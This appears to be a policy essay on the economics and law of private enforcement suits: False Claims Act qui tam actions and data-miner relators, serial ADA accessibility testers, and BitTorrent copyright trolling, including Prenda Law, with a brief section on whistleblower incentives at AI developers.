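A relator's reward depends on money the government has already lost, whereas much of a suit's value may come from fraud it prevents. Suppose a clinic overbills Medicare by $100,000 a year and a nurse notices after one year. Treble damages would be $300,000, and a 25% share would give the relator $75,000. Leder-Luis cites a 2013 estimate that a typical professional malpractice suit cost about $122,000, and at that cost the nurse and a lawyer would not sue. Yet stopping the fraud would save $100,000 every year afterward. This is one of Shavell's reasons for expecting too few suits, and it applies here even though the law pays people to sue.

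To measure how much spending suits prevent, Leder-Luis studied the four largest groups of Medicare cases that he could trace in the programme's payment records for 1999–2016. For each group, he estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. He based this estimate on a weighted mix of other spending, such as payments for other treatments, that had risen in a similar way without facing a suit. Suspicious spending had often grown so fast that no other spending matched it at the time, so he also used spending that had followed a similar path in earlier or later years, shifted in time to line up with the suspected fraud. He then added up the gap between actual and estimated spending over the five years after the first suit, giving less weight to later savings.

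| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated savings for Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Needless hospital stays for a spine procedure | $214 million | $281 million |
| Other needless hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion |

The savings total $18.9 billion, compared with $1.9 billion in settlements. In the spine cases, hospitals had allegedly admitted patients for short stays that paid $6,000–11,000, although the procedure could safely be done without admission for $500–2,000. After the suits, inpatient spending fell by $539 million relative to the estimate, and outpatient spending rose by $258 million. Hospitals seem to have moved patients to the cheaper setting, and Leder-Luis found no evidence that this harmed them. The Botox suits had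 no such effect. About two months after the manufacturer settled over promoting the drug for headaches, the FDA approved it for migraine.

More than nine-tenths of the savings come from the first row. Hospitals had raised those payments by exploiting a formula that Medicare stopped using in 2004, little more than a year after the first suit. The new rules may explain part of the fall in payments that the study attributes to litigation, although the suits may have helped bring about those rules.

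Other assumptions give different totals. The savings are $5.56 billion if spending would have stayed level without the suits, and $13.7 billion if it would have kept rising in a straight line. Another version of the main method, which adjusts for changes common to each calendar month, gives $27.6 billion. Even the lowest figure is almost three times the settlements. Leder-Luis put the federal government's cost of handling health care qui tam suits at no more than $108.5 million in 2018.

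There is therefore good evidence that some large, successful suits saved far more than they recovered, but much weaker evidence that the average suit did. The four groups account for about 7% of the money from health care settlements, and Leder-Luis chose them for their size. He also excluded any effect on other kinds of fraud, which could make his estimate too low. But nearly two-thirds of the health care suits in his records recovered nothing, and he does not estimate what those suits deterred.

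### Insiders and data miners

Relators have traditionally been insiders, such as a hospital employee who can see that the diagnosis on a bill is false because they have access to the real one, which outsiders lack. The Department of Justice's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* describes a newer kind of relator, the data miner, who analyses public government data for signs of fraud. Data miners have filed more than 45% of all qui tam suits since the start of fiscal 2024. Based on the totals the department had reported by April 2026, that is roughly 1,400 suits in just over two and a half years.

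Many of these suits concerned pandemic loans, because the Small Business Administration had published data on the borrowers and anyone could compare a company's loan with the eligibility rules. Orrick's *Ninth Circuit finds False Claims Act public disclosure bar did not preclude* (2026) summarises a July 2026 ruling in one such case. A relator had accused a mortgage lender of lying to get a loan of nearly $5 million. A government website listed the lender's industry code, and the programme generally excluded lending businesses. The trial court ruled that the website had already disclosed the alleged fraud. The appeals court disagreed, because some lenders qualified for exceptions and the code alone did not show whether this one did.

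The same relator had inferred from the floor area of one office that the lender exaggerated its number of employees. Both courts found this speculative, although the Ninth Circuit gave the relator another chance to support it. In a 2025 case, the D.C. Circuit held that a relator who admitted relying on "publicly accessible data" could not be an original source. A data miner's suit can therefore fail either because the public record reveals the fraud so clearly that the public-disclosure bar applies, or because the record reveals too little to support the accusation.

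The government has so far obtained about 840 settlements and judgments over pandemic relief, worth more than $850 million. More than three-quarters involved defendants in cases that the department started itself, often with data that outsiders cannot see. The department takes this as a sign that qui tam suits over these loans succeed less often. But the figures do not give a success rate, because they leave out how many cases the department and private plaintiffs each began, and many qui tam suits may still be under seal.

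Data miners have increased the volume of fraud searches much more than their range. TAF Coalition found that almost all the growth in new suits in 2025 came from fraud outside health care and defence. Suits over such fraud produced only $306 million of that year's qui tam recoveries. Some of the new suits may recover money later, but the pattern is also consistent with data miners searching where data are public and easy to check. A public dataset may never show that a diagnosis was false, even when an employee knows it.

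AI tools make this kind of search easier. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) quotes a lawyer who now sees 10 to 20 pages with citations where complaints once had a paragraph. Another lawyer, a former federal prosecutor, said that government fraud lawyers were "being deluged". Most of the lawyers quoted defend companies and have reason to dislike the new suits, but DLA Piper's *DOJ launches FOCUS initiative to triage data miners* (2026) also reports that the pandemic-loan complaints strained the department's capacity. Government screening does not guarantee accuracy either. One of the defence lawyers described a client who received a subpoena because the government had misread a statistical outlier.

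In April 2026 the department responded with an initiative called FOCUS. Data miners can meet its lawyers to explain how their signals correlate with fraud, and the department gives priority to those whose methods look reliable. It advises them to consider innocent explanations and to show why the defendant probably knew the claim was false. Nobody has to attend a meeting before suing, so the initiative doesn't limit how many suits relators can file.

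### Whether private people may sue for the government

Companies facing these suits have also argued that qui tam suits violate the Constitution. The Appointments Clause specifies who may appoint officers of the United States, and relators appoint themselves. In 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle in Florida dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, who had accused medical providers of misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare. Mizelle reasoned that a relator is an officer because a relator holds a continuing position and exercises significant federal authority.

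The Eleventh Circuit overturned that decision on 1 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Next Stop, Supreme Court* (2026), the court reasoned that relators do not hold a continuing position. Their role is temporary and personal, since nobody takes over if they drop out, and they receive no regular pay, only a single award if they win. The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority.

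The Eleventh Circuit also sent two other arguments back to the trial court, according to Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit's Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open*. The first is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so Congress cannot give private people the power to enforce the law for the United States. The second is that the president lacks enough control over relators to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. The Jackson case helps defenders of the Act answer the second argument, because the government ended a suit that it had earlier allowed to proceed.

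Every appeals court that has ruled on whether qui tam suits are constitutional has upheld them, but the issue is now before the Third Circuit in the Janssen appeal and the Fifth Circuit in another case. Two Fifth Circuit judges have written that they see serious constitutional problems with the suits. Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett have shown interest in taking up the issue, and it takes four justices to accept a case. People who sue a company over their own injuries do not face this objection, because they do not claim to act for the United States.

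### What carries over to AI

The False Claims Act covers false claims for government money, so most harmful chatbot answers are outside it. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs bought the chatbot in the earlier warfarin example under a contract requiring tests of its answers about drug combinations. If the developer knowingly and falsely certified that it had run the tests, its invoices could be false claims. The closest existing cases are against contractors that knowingly violated federal cybersecurity requirements, and the Justice Department says it continues to pursue such cases.

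Even in the veterans' case, an outsider could prove only part of the claim. The paralegal's 200 prompts might show that the chatbot gave bad advice, but it would take someone like an engineer with the test records to show that the developer knew its certificate was false. The engineer's suit would still be subject to government screening. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are all Fortune 100 companies, the kind of defendant that Engstrom found the department less willing to sue. Officials who rely on an AI system, or want the industry to grow, might also ask a court to dismiss the suit on policy grounds.

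Lawmakers have so far offered AI employees protection from retaliation but no reward for reporting. Senator Charles Grassley, who led the 1986 changes to the False Claims Act, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would forbid companies to retaliate against workers who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or serious dangers to public safety. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, including legal fees, but not a share of any fine. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects certain safety employees of frontier AI developers and lets a successful plaintiff recover legal fees, but it also offers no reward. The European Union's AI Act relies on the bloc's general whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation but does not require rewards.

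Such protection makes reporting less risky, which may be enough for employees who have already seen something alarming and mainly fear losing their jobs. But it gives nobody a financial reason to look for problems, and it does nothing for an outside tester who has no job at the company to lose. Protection can also fail. The False Claims Act forbids retaliation too, but the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Jackson's claim over her firing. The trial court had found that she did not adequately allege that she made complaints of the kind the Act protects, or that Ventavia knew of any such complaints. Grassley's bill would cover safety warnings more directly, because a worker would not have to connect the danger to a false claim for government money.

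Some AI employees can already seek a reward under securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The agency brings the case itself, which avoids the dispute over private people suing on behalf of the United States. An engineer who reported that a company had lied to investors about a model's safety might qualify, but would not if the company had told investors the truth about the same danger.

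## Disability-access testers and repeat plaintiffs

Disability-access testers search shops and websites for barriers. Like data miners who search public records for fraud, they need no inside information, but no government office screens the testers' suits. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) requires businesses that serve the public to be accessible to disabled people. Someone who encounters a barrier can sue without first complaining to an agency or warning the owner. A small number of plaintiffs and law firms file most of the suits.

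### Why a single suit rarely pays

Congress gave ADA plaintiffs the same remedies as the plaintiffs in *Newman*, an injunction and legal fees but no damages. The attorney general can seek damages and penalties but rarely sues. *The Perversity of Limited Civil Rights Remedies* (Bagenstos 2006) cites a count of 107 Justice Department settlements in ten years over "public accommodations", the legal term for shops, hotels, restaurants and similar businesses.

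Courts award the winning lawyer the market rate for the hours worked, with nothing extra for the risk of losing, so a lawyer who wins half the time earns half as much per hour as one whose clients always pay. In *Buckhannon* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled out fees when a defendant gives in voluntarily before the court has ordered anything. A shop owner who responds to a suit by building a ramp can therefore end the case without owing the plaintiff's lawyer anything.

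Some states also allow damages. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act lets a plaintiff claim at least $4,000 per violation, and a repair made after the suit is filed does not cancel that claim.

Suppose a lawyer who knows the access rules reuses an old complaint, so each new suit costs only $1,000. Of the owners sued, 40% make the repair at once, 40% settle, and 20% never pay anything. An owner who settles pays $5,000 toward legal fees and, in California, another $4,000 in damages. The lawyer and client together can then expect the following:

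| | ADA only | ADA and Unruh Act |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if the owner repairs at once | $0 | $4,000 |
| Payment if the owner settles | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Average payment per suit | $2,000 | $5,200 |
| Average profit per suit | $1,000 | $4,200 |

A newcomer would first have to learn the rules, which might take $4,500 worth of time, so the first suit loses money on average under either law. Recovering that investment takes five suits under the ADA alone and two with the Unruh Act. Damages reduce the number of suits a lawyer needs to stay in business, but they also make each extra suit about four times as profitable.

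Bagenstos used the first half of this reasoning to explain why the same names appear on so many complaints. The access rules are long and require many case-by-case judgments, so a specialist can work at lower cost than a newcomer and is better at choosing cases that will win. Lawyers who sue out of conviction have no reason to stop at one business when so many others break the law.

He also explained why these lawyers seldom send a warning before suing, though some other statutes require one. A warning gives the owner time to make the repair before the lawyer files, and the lawyer then earns nothing for prompting it.

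### Suing without wanting to visit

A tester who finds a barrier from home may not plan to visit the business. Three Supreme Court cases bear on whether such a tester has standing in federal court.

In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company told a Black tester that it had no apartments available and told a white tester that it did. The Fair Housing Act forbids lying to anyone about vacancies because of their race. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue, even though she did not intend to rent, because the company had denied her truthful information that the Act entitled her to.

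*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) narrowed what counts as an injury. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court allowed 1,853 of them to sue over the error because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. It held that the others had suffered no concrete harm, although their files contained the same error. The Court added that not receiving information is not an injury unless it has some adverse effect.

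The third case concerned Deborah Laufer, a wheelchair user in Florida who searched the web for hotels that failed to describe their accessible rooms, which a federal regulation requires them to do. She filed more than 600 suits in five years and often offered to settle at once for $10,000 in legal fees and a correction. One suit was against an inn in Maine that she had no intention of visiting. When the U.S. Supreme Court took up that suit in *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* (2023), three federal appeals courts had ruled that she had standing and three that she did not.

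The Supreme Court never decided whether Laufer had standing. While the case was pending, a Maryland court suspended one of her lawyers for lying to hotels about fees, though an appeals court later set the suspension aside because he had not received proper notice of the charges. Laufer dropped her remaining suits and promised to file no more, and the Court dismissed the case as moot. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only justice to give a view on standing, would have ruled against her because the ADA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, bans discrimination without creating a right to information.

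Koya (2026), in the University of Cincinnati Law Review, reports that federal courts now dismiss more suits by plaintiffs who cannot show that they meant to visit the business they sued, and that plaintiffs are moving to state courts with looser rules. Someone who prompts a chatbot only to record its errors could face the same objection in federal court.

### The case against Potter Handy

California tried to discourage repeat plaintiffs by making each suit more expensive. Since 2015, its rules have treated anyone who filed ten or more suits over physical access in the previous year as a high-frequency litigant. These plaintiffs must pay an extra $1,000 to file, disclose how many earlier suits they filed, and explain what brought them to the area and why they wanted to use the business. In the example above, the fee would cut the average profit from $4,200 to $3,200, still much more than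 the ADA alone offers.

The rules apply only in state courts. In 2022 the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued Potter Handy, a law firm that they said filed thousands of ADA suits a year in federal courts in California. The San Francisco District Attorney's *People v. Potter Handy LLP et al* (2022) alleges that the firm used an ADA claim to get into federal court, where it could add a claim under the state's Unruh Act and demand $4,000 per violation without facing the state's restrictions.

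To have standing in federal court, the firm's clients had to say that they had encountered a barrier and intended to return once the owner removed it. The prosecutors alleged that the firm knew these statements were false. They also alleged that it targeted small businesses, especially those owned by immigrants, with little regard for whether the businesses had broken the law. They asked for an injunction, repayment of the settlements and $2,500 per violation of the state's unfair competition law.

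A trial court dismissed the suit in August 2022. The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *People v. Potter Handy, LLP* (2023), three days after the *Acheson* ruling. To spare honest plaintiffs the fear of retaliation, California's litigation privilege shields statements in court filings from most later civil suits, even if they were made in bad faith. The judges saw no need for an exception because prosecutors could still bring criminal charges for deceiving a court, and the State Bar could discipline the lawyers. They assumed for the ruling that the allegations were true, so the allegations were never tested in the case.

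Before the prosecutors sued, federal judges in California had already begun to discourage such suits by refusing to hear the Unruh Act claims. Plaintiffs still filed 2,426 ADA suits in the state's federal courts in the first half of 2026, nearly half the national total (Vu, Launey and Ryan, 2026).

### How many suits, and who files them

Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends businesses against these suits, keeps the best running count of them. The table combines totals from Ryan's *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Numbers Rebound to 8,800 in 2024* with the 2025 total and the website figures from Launey and Vu (2026). The last column is the total minus the website suits, which leaves mostly suits over physical premises.

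| Year | Federal Title III suits | Over websites | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11,452 | 2,895 | 8,557 |
| 2022 | 8,694 | 3,255 | 5,439 |
| 2023 | about 8,200 | 2,794 | about 5,400 |
| 2024 | 8,800 | 2,452 | 6,348 |
| 2025 | 8,667 | 3,117 | 5,550 |

Plaintiffs filed another 5,006 suits in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the year's total would exceed 10,000 for the first time since 2021. These figures exclude state courts. UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, expects website suits alone to pass 6,000 in 2026, according to Equidox's *2026 Midyear Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026).

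A few filers account for many of the ADA suits. Koya cites a U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimate that people who file at least eight suits a year brought more than 80% of the 103,172 ADA suits filed between 2009 and 2023. The Chamber lobbies against such suits, but court records also show a similar concentration. Vu and colleagues found that one firm filed 336 of the 505 suits in Illinois in the first half of 2026, and another filed 121 of the 124 in Minnesota. The work has also attracted people from other kinds of mass litigation, including Paul Hansmeier, a lawyer known for copyright suits.

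Because so few firms are involved, a change in the law can quickly move the suits elsewhere. Federal website suits in California fell from 360 in 2021 to 4 in 2025, after state and federal appeals courts concluded that the ADA does not cover online-only businesses. In New York they fell from 2,560 in 2022 to 1,021 in 2025 as judges demanded more proof of standing, and Launey and Vu report that many plaintiffs there went to state courts instead. In Florida, federal suits doubled in a single year. All of these shifts could have happened without any change in how accessible websites were in each state.

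### AI tools and suits without lawyers

AI chatbots can further reduce the cost of a suit by drafting the complaint. Vu (2025) counted 1,774 federal ADA Title III suits by people without lawyers in 2024 and 1,867 in the first nine months of 2025, a 40% rise in the monthly average. She believes most of the self-represented opponents her firm meets use AI, because they cite nonexistent cases and produce briefs faster than anyone could type.

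Larger studies support the general trend. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the self-represented share of non-prisoner federal civil cases stayed near 11% for almost two decades, then reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. In the same study, an AI-text detector run on 1,600 complaints flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) used prisoners' petitions in the same districts as a comparison group and estimated a rise of 6.6 percentage points by 2025. Every internet user got access to chatbots at about the same time, so neither study can prove that AI caused the rise.

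The evidence is weaker for ADA suits in particular. Shah and Levy found that people without lawyers brought only 5.3% of ADA suits outside employment before 2023, and they group these suits with case types where that share has barely changed since. At 5.3%, fewer than 500 of the 8,800 suits in 2024 would have been brought without a lawyer, far below Vu's 1,774. Her search may have picked up many suits that mention the ADA among other complaints.

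So far, newcomers seem to be using AI more than the serial filers for whom Koya expects it to be a "force multiplier." In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for traces of AI drafting in self-represented complaints about civil rights and various other federal statutes. Complaints with such traces were more likely than the rest to come from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample. These complaints also cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Defendants still have to spend money responding to complaints that courts later dismiss.

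### Access after the suit

Almost nobody has measured whether these suits make businesses more accessible. Leder-Luis could trace the effect of fraud suits in Medicare's payment records, but there is no comparable record of which shops a wheelchair user can enter. Researchers could visit a sample of businesses before and after they are sued and compare them with similar businesses that were not sued.

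The older evidence concerns the ADA as a whole and does not show what happened at the businesses that plaintiffs sued. Bagenstos cites an access consultant who told Congress in 2000 that probably fewer than one building in ten complied, and studies that found the Act had not significantly increased disabled people's participation in public, civic and economic life. These findings suggest that the first fifteen years of enforcement left most barriers in place.

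A business can respond to the threat of a suit without fixing much by adding an overlay to its website, a program installed with a line or two of code. The overlay runs in the visitor's browser, where it tries to correct accessibility faults without changing the underlying site. Overlays appeal to website owners because a subscription costs far less than rebuilding a site, and because some sellers have promised compliance with the law.

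The promise can be false. UsableNet's *ADA Website Compliance Lawsuit Tracker* reports that in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered the overlay company accessiBe to pay $1 million for misleading claims about its automated tool. UsableNet competes with overlay sellers, but the order came from the government. The agency had alleged that the tool did not make websites meet the usual technical guidelines, although accessiBe advertised that it did.

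Suppose a shop sells shoes online and none of its product photos has a text description. Blind customers use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud, and without descriptions they cannot tell one shoe from another. Software that labels every photo "image" would let the site pass an automated scan for missing descriptions, but these customers still couldn't tell the shoes apart. A tester who relied on the scan would move on to another site without noticing the problem, which using a screen reader would have revealed at once.

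### Enforcement or extortion

Critics regard the repeat suits as a way to extract money, and Laufer's $10,000 offers fit that description. *Preserving Protections* (Perry and Liegel 2023), a report for the Chamber of Commerce, describes a "litigation cottage industry" in which lawyers' fees matter more than access. An essay in Law & Liberty argues that Congress expected little abuse because it had ruled out damages, and forgot that lawyers would sue for the fees alone.

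Bagenstos saw good reason to believe that most businesses sued by repeat plaintiffs were breaking the law. He objected to judges who dismissed cases or refused fees because a plaintiff had filed many others. He argued that complaints about abuse lead to tighter limits on remedies. Those limits leave only high-volume law firms bringing these cases, and the firms' conduct then produces more complaints. The Regulatory Review's *Debunking Disability Enforcement Myths* (2021) likewise argues that the ADA is badly underenforced and that its drafters plainly intended private people to sue.

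A settlement does not establish whether the owner broke the law. As in Shavell's example of a groundless suit, an owner may pay to avoid the cost of a defence, whether or not the ramp is too steep. The number of suits does not prove that they are groundless either, since a hundred hotels can leave the same accessibility information off their websites. A plaintiff who falsely claims to be planning to return commits a separate wrong, which the federal standing rules encourage because a tester who admits to having no such plan may lose the case.

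Bagenstos convincingly explains why repeat filers dominate, but allowing damages would not necessarily get rid of them. California allows damages and has more federal suits than any other state, as one would expect if damages make every suit more profitable. Better remedies might bring in lawyers who otherwise couldn't afford to take a single serious case, but they would also give the high-volume firms more reason to continue.

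Damages would not change which barriers are easiest to find, either. Launey and Vu point out that website suits are easy to bring because plaintiffs "don't even need to leave their homes". Such suits grew from 25% of the federal total in 2021 to 36% in 2025. Laufer searched for missing room descriptions, which she could check for from Florida in a few minutes. A hotel could add the descriptions without altering any rooms.

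Much of the litigation effort goes to the technical faults that are easiest to check, so coverage of serious barriers can remain low even as filings approach a record. A deaf patient, for example, may learn only at an appointment that a clinic will not provide a sign-language interpreter. To document such refusals, a tester would have to book visits one at a time and gather separate evidence for each, and in that time a law firm could scan a thousand websites for missing image descriptions.

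## Copyright suits built on statutory damages and quick settlements

Monitoring file-sharing networks with software is even cheaper than scanning websites for missing image descriptions, and some film companies have made a business of suing the people the software records. Unlike most disability-access plaintiffs, these companies can claim damages of up to $150,000 per film. Critics call such plaintiffs copyright trolls, a term they use for both lawyers who fake violations and copyright owners with valid claims.

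### From an internet address to a settlement offer

Most of these suits concern BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files. It cuts a film into thousands of pieces, and the people downloading the film, called a swarm, send each other the pieces they have. Each computer in the swarm shows an IP address, a number that usually leads back to a customer's internet connection.

Sag and Haskell (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts of Copyright Trolling*, describe how a copyright owner uses the threat of statutory damages to collect settlements. A monitoring company joins BitTorrent swarms and records the IP addresses that share its client's film. The owner sues "John Doe", a placeholder for the unidentified defendant, and asks the court for a subpoena ordering the internet provider to identify the customer. The owner's lawyer then writes to the customer, threatening enormous damages and offering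 to settle for $2,000 to $8,000. The owner settles as many cases as it can and drops almost all the rest.

Sag (2015), in *Copyright Trolling, An Empirical Study*, gives the profit from one suit as

*N* × (*P* × *Y* − *C*) − *F*,

where *N* is the number of defendants, *P* the average settlement, *Y* the share who settle, *C* the cost of pursuing each defendant and *F* the fixed cost of monitoring and starting the case. In Sag's example an owner sues 5,000 people at once, with settlements of $3,000, costs of $1,000 per defendant and fixed costs of $100,000. If 30% settle, the formula gives a loss of $600,000 (Sag's article prints $150,000, an arithmetic slip). If 60% settle, the owner makes $3.9 million.

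Pornography accounted for 1,267 of the 1,667 John Doe copyright suits that Sag counted in 2013. One likely reason is that many people will pay to keep their names out of a public lawsuit about pornography, whether or not they downloaded the film.

### Why an innocent person pays

Statutory damages for copyright infringement range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and courts have often found infringement wilful when the infringer merely should have known better. When someone downloads a film, the owner loses at most the price of the film, about $20.

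An account holder who did nothing wrong might still see a 5% chance that a court will find against her. Sag estimates that the damages and the other side's legal fees could easily exceed $100,000, so that chance alone costs her $5,000 on average. She also needs a lawyer, and in TorrentFreak's *Law Professor Shows How to Fight Copyright Trolls* (2017), Sag says that an average lawyer would spend 50 to 100 hours just working out what is wrong with such a case and how to respond. At $300 an hour, 50 hours cost $15,000.

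Judges in copyright cases may order the loser to pay the winner's fees, but they don't have to. A $3,000 settlement is cheaper for the account holder than fighting, which would cost an average of $5,750 if winners always recovered their fees and $20,000 if they never did.

Without statutory damages, fighting the suit would cost the defendant about $750 on average, assuming she would owe only the price of the $20 film and her own lawyer's bill if she lost, and would always recover her fees if she won. The copyright owner would also have little reason to sue.

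Juries have made the threat believable. In *Capitol Records v. Thomas*, a jury awarded $1.92 million for 24 songs that would have cost less than $54. An appeals court later allowed $222,000, still more than 4,000 times the price.

### How many suits, and how good the evidence is

Record companies developed the method of using the threat of statutory damages to get quick settlements. Between 2003 and 2008, their trade association sent demands to more than 35,000 people. Sag does not call that campaign trolling, because its purpose was to scare people back to legal music. From 2010, film companies sued to make money. Lawyers for the producer of *The Hurt Locker*, whose suits named 24,500 defendants, spoke openly of creating a "revenue stream".

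John Doe copyright suits rose from 77 in 2010 to 2,930 in 2015, when they made up 58% of all federal copyright suits. One suit can name thousands of people, so these counts understate how many were targeted. Sag and Haskell found at least 170,000 targeted addresses since 2010. One pornography company, Malibu Media, filed 62% of the John Doe suits in 2015 and 2016.

The copyright owners often presented little evidence. In one suit over the film *Elf-Man*, the investigator's computer had exchanged 16,397 bytes with the defendant's IP address, equal to about a tenth of a second of an 87-minute film. When two BitTorrent users connect, each one's software reports which pieces it has, so Sag and Haskell believe the owners must have better evidence of how much a person downloaded but leave it out of their complaints.

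In at least 485 cases, copyright owners relied on a company called Crystal Bay Corporation and its software consultant, Darren M. Griffin. Sag and Haskell concluded that Griffin does not appear to exist.

Even a perfect record of a download would identify only an internet connection, which relatives, guests and neighbours may share and a stranger can break into. A plaintiff's lawyer told a Michigan court that about 95% of defendants say someone else did it. Defence lawyers told Sag and Haskell that as many as a third of their clients were innocent. Sag and Haskell, who had studied a number of the cases, found the estimate plausible, though defence lawyers have an interest in making that claim and innocent people may be more likely to hire a lawyer. In about 10,000 suits, owners won on the merits only against defendants who admitted infringing. Owners rarely took a contested case to judgment,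 so this doesn't mean the other defendants were innocent.

Balganesh and Gelbach (2016) disagreed with Sag's alarm, arguing that these suits resemble antitrust and securities cases, which also make sense only when someone combines many small claims. The economics are similar, but in a securities class action the many individuals are the plaintiffs, and the company they sue has its own lawyers. In a BitTorrent suit the individuals are the defendants, and each has to decide alone whether to pay for a defence.

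### Prenda Law

Prenda Law, a firm associated with the lawyers John Steele, Paul Hansmeier and Paul Duffy, created the violations it sued over. Steele and Hansmeier set up companies, including AF Holdings and Ingenuity 13, to hold the copyrights to pornographic films, some of which the two men had filmed themselves. They uploaded films to file-sharing sites and sued people who downloaded them. The settlement amount in a letter from May 2011 was $2,900. According to reports that Sag cites, Prenda posted on its website the names of people who refused to settle.

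Sag and Haskell point out that an owner who uploads a film to a file-sharing network has probably authorised people to download it. The lawyers therefore had to conceal their part in the scheme. They put the name of Alan Cooper, a caretaker who had worked for Steele, on copyright documents without Cooper's permission. When judges became less willing to let them identify many people through one suit, Steele and Hansmeier made up computer break-ins. They found people who agreed to be sued over these, then used the cases to subpoena the names of others.

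In May 2013, Judge Otis Wright in Los Angeles sanctioned the lawyers for deceiving the courts. He found that they had set their settlement price "just below the cost of a bare-bones defense". A month later, a defendant in Florida presented evidence that someone inside the firm had uploaded its films. Federal prosecutors charged Steele and Hansmeier in December 2016, after Duffy had died. Both pleaded guilty. In 2019 a judge sentenced Hansmeier to 14 years in prison and Steele, who had cooperated, to five.

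Few of Prenda's targets spent anything on disproving its false accusations, since settling was cheaper. The firm collected millions of dollars before the few who fought back exposed it. Landes and Posner had expected false accusations to be a poor investment.

As the copyright business collapsed, Hansmeier began suing small businesses in Minnesota under the ADA, bringing dozens of cases over access barriers. He filed many of the suits on behalf of a group called the Disability Support Alliance, and again sought quick settlements. The state's supreme court suspended him from practising law in 2016. In both kinds of suit, he could reuse a complaint and offer to settle for less than a defence would cost. But the access barriers existed whether or not anyone sued, while some of the downloads happened only because Prenda had uploaded the film.

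### What the courts changed

At first, judges disagreed over whether a copyright owner could sue a whole swarm at once. Some considered a swarm a cooperative effort. Others objected that its members might have taken part months apart, and an expert estimated that the average member contacts less than 1% of the others. In 2014, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against AF Holdings, which had sued 1,058 people in a single case. The judges said the company could not have believed in good faith that the trial court had jurisdiction over most of the defendants.

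Suing each of the 5,000 people in Sag's example separately, at $400 per filing, would add about $2 million to the owner's costs. An owner who gets 60% of defendants to settle would still make $1.9 million, before paying for the extra paperwork. At 40%, a profit of $900,000 would become a loss of $1.1 million. The higher cost therefore deters owners whose defendants are less willing to pay, but those owners don't necessarily have the weakest evidence.

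The Righthaven cases concerned who may sue. In 2010 and 2011 Righthaven, a Nevada company, looked for blogs that had reposted newspaper articles, acquired the copyright to each article from the newspaper, and sued. A secret agreement left the newspaper with every right except the right to sue. Judges held that only the owner of a real right under copyright law, such as the right to copy or distribute a work, can sue over it, so a copyright owner cannot sell the right to sue by itself. Congress, by contrast, can give qui tam relators part of the government's claim. The suits failed and Righthaven became insolvent. Sag points out that a lawyer on a contingency fee has nearly the same incentives as Righthaven without owning anything, so these rulings did not affect the BitTorrent suits.

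In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the owner of a film sued the operator of an adult foster care home because the internet account was in his name. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that this was not enough to identify him as the infringer and that the owner must allege "something more". Courts have since accepted downloads that match a defendant's career or social media interests as "something more". One court rejected a claim against a 75-year-old with basic computer skills who lived in an apartment complex, even though someone had used the connection to infringe over a long period.

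The ruling helps only people who refuse to settle early. A copyright owner can still use a subpoena to identify someone and then offer a settlement before having to defend its evidence.

According to TorrentFreak's *Lawsuits Continue to Put U.S. BitTorrent Pirates in a Financial Hurt Locker*, nearly all rights holders gave up after these changes. The exception is Strike 3 Holdings, an adult-film company. TorrentFreak's *‘Copyright Troll’ Has Already Filed Over 1,000 Piracy Lawsuits This Year* (2022) reports that the company has searched social media and asked for data from Google and Netflix to supply the "something more".

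Strike 3 filed 2,788 suits in 2022 (TorrentFreak, *Strike 3 Filed a Record Number of Piracy Lawsuits This Year*, 2022) and 4,088 in 2025 (TorrentFreak, *Strike 3's Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025*, 2025). More than two-thirds of the 2025 suits had closed by year's end. A June 2026 column in the Miami Herald put the total since 2017 at more than 21,000. Legal experts cited in WDEF's *Porn Company Files Thousands Of Lawsuits Against Its Own Viewers* estimate that settlements could bring in $20–30 million a year. Filing fees for 4,088 suits come to only about $1.6 million.

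Individual judges have had trouble stopping the company. In 2018 Judge Royce Lamberth denied it a subpoena, complaining that it treated his court "not as a citadel of justice, but as an ATM". An appeals court reversed him in 2020, holding that he had improperly weighed the films' content and the company's litigation tactics.

### Three abuses under one name

Sag defines a troll as someone who systematically asserts rights they do not have, makes poorly supported claims or seeks disproportionate remedies. Defining trolls by conduct is better than defining them by who owns the copyright, but "poorly supported" can describe both an invented violation and a real one blamed on the wrong person. It is more useful to separate invented violations, weak evidence of who committed a violation, and real violations where the demand exceeds the harm.

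Requiring stronger proof of who downloaded a film would protect an account holder whose neighbour did it, but not people who themselves downloaded a film that Prenda had uploaded as bait. To expose the baiting, a court has to learn where the file came from, and the plaintiff may be the only one who knows.

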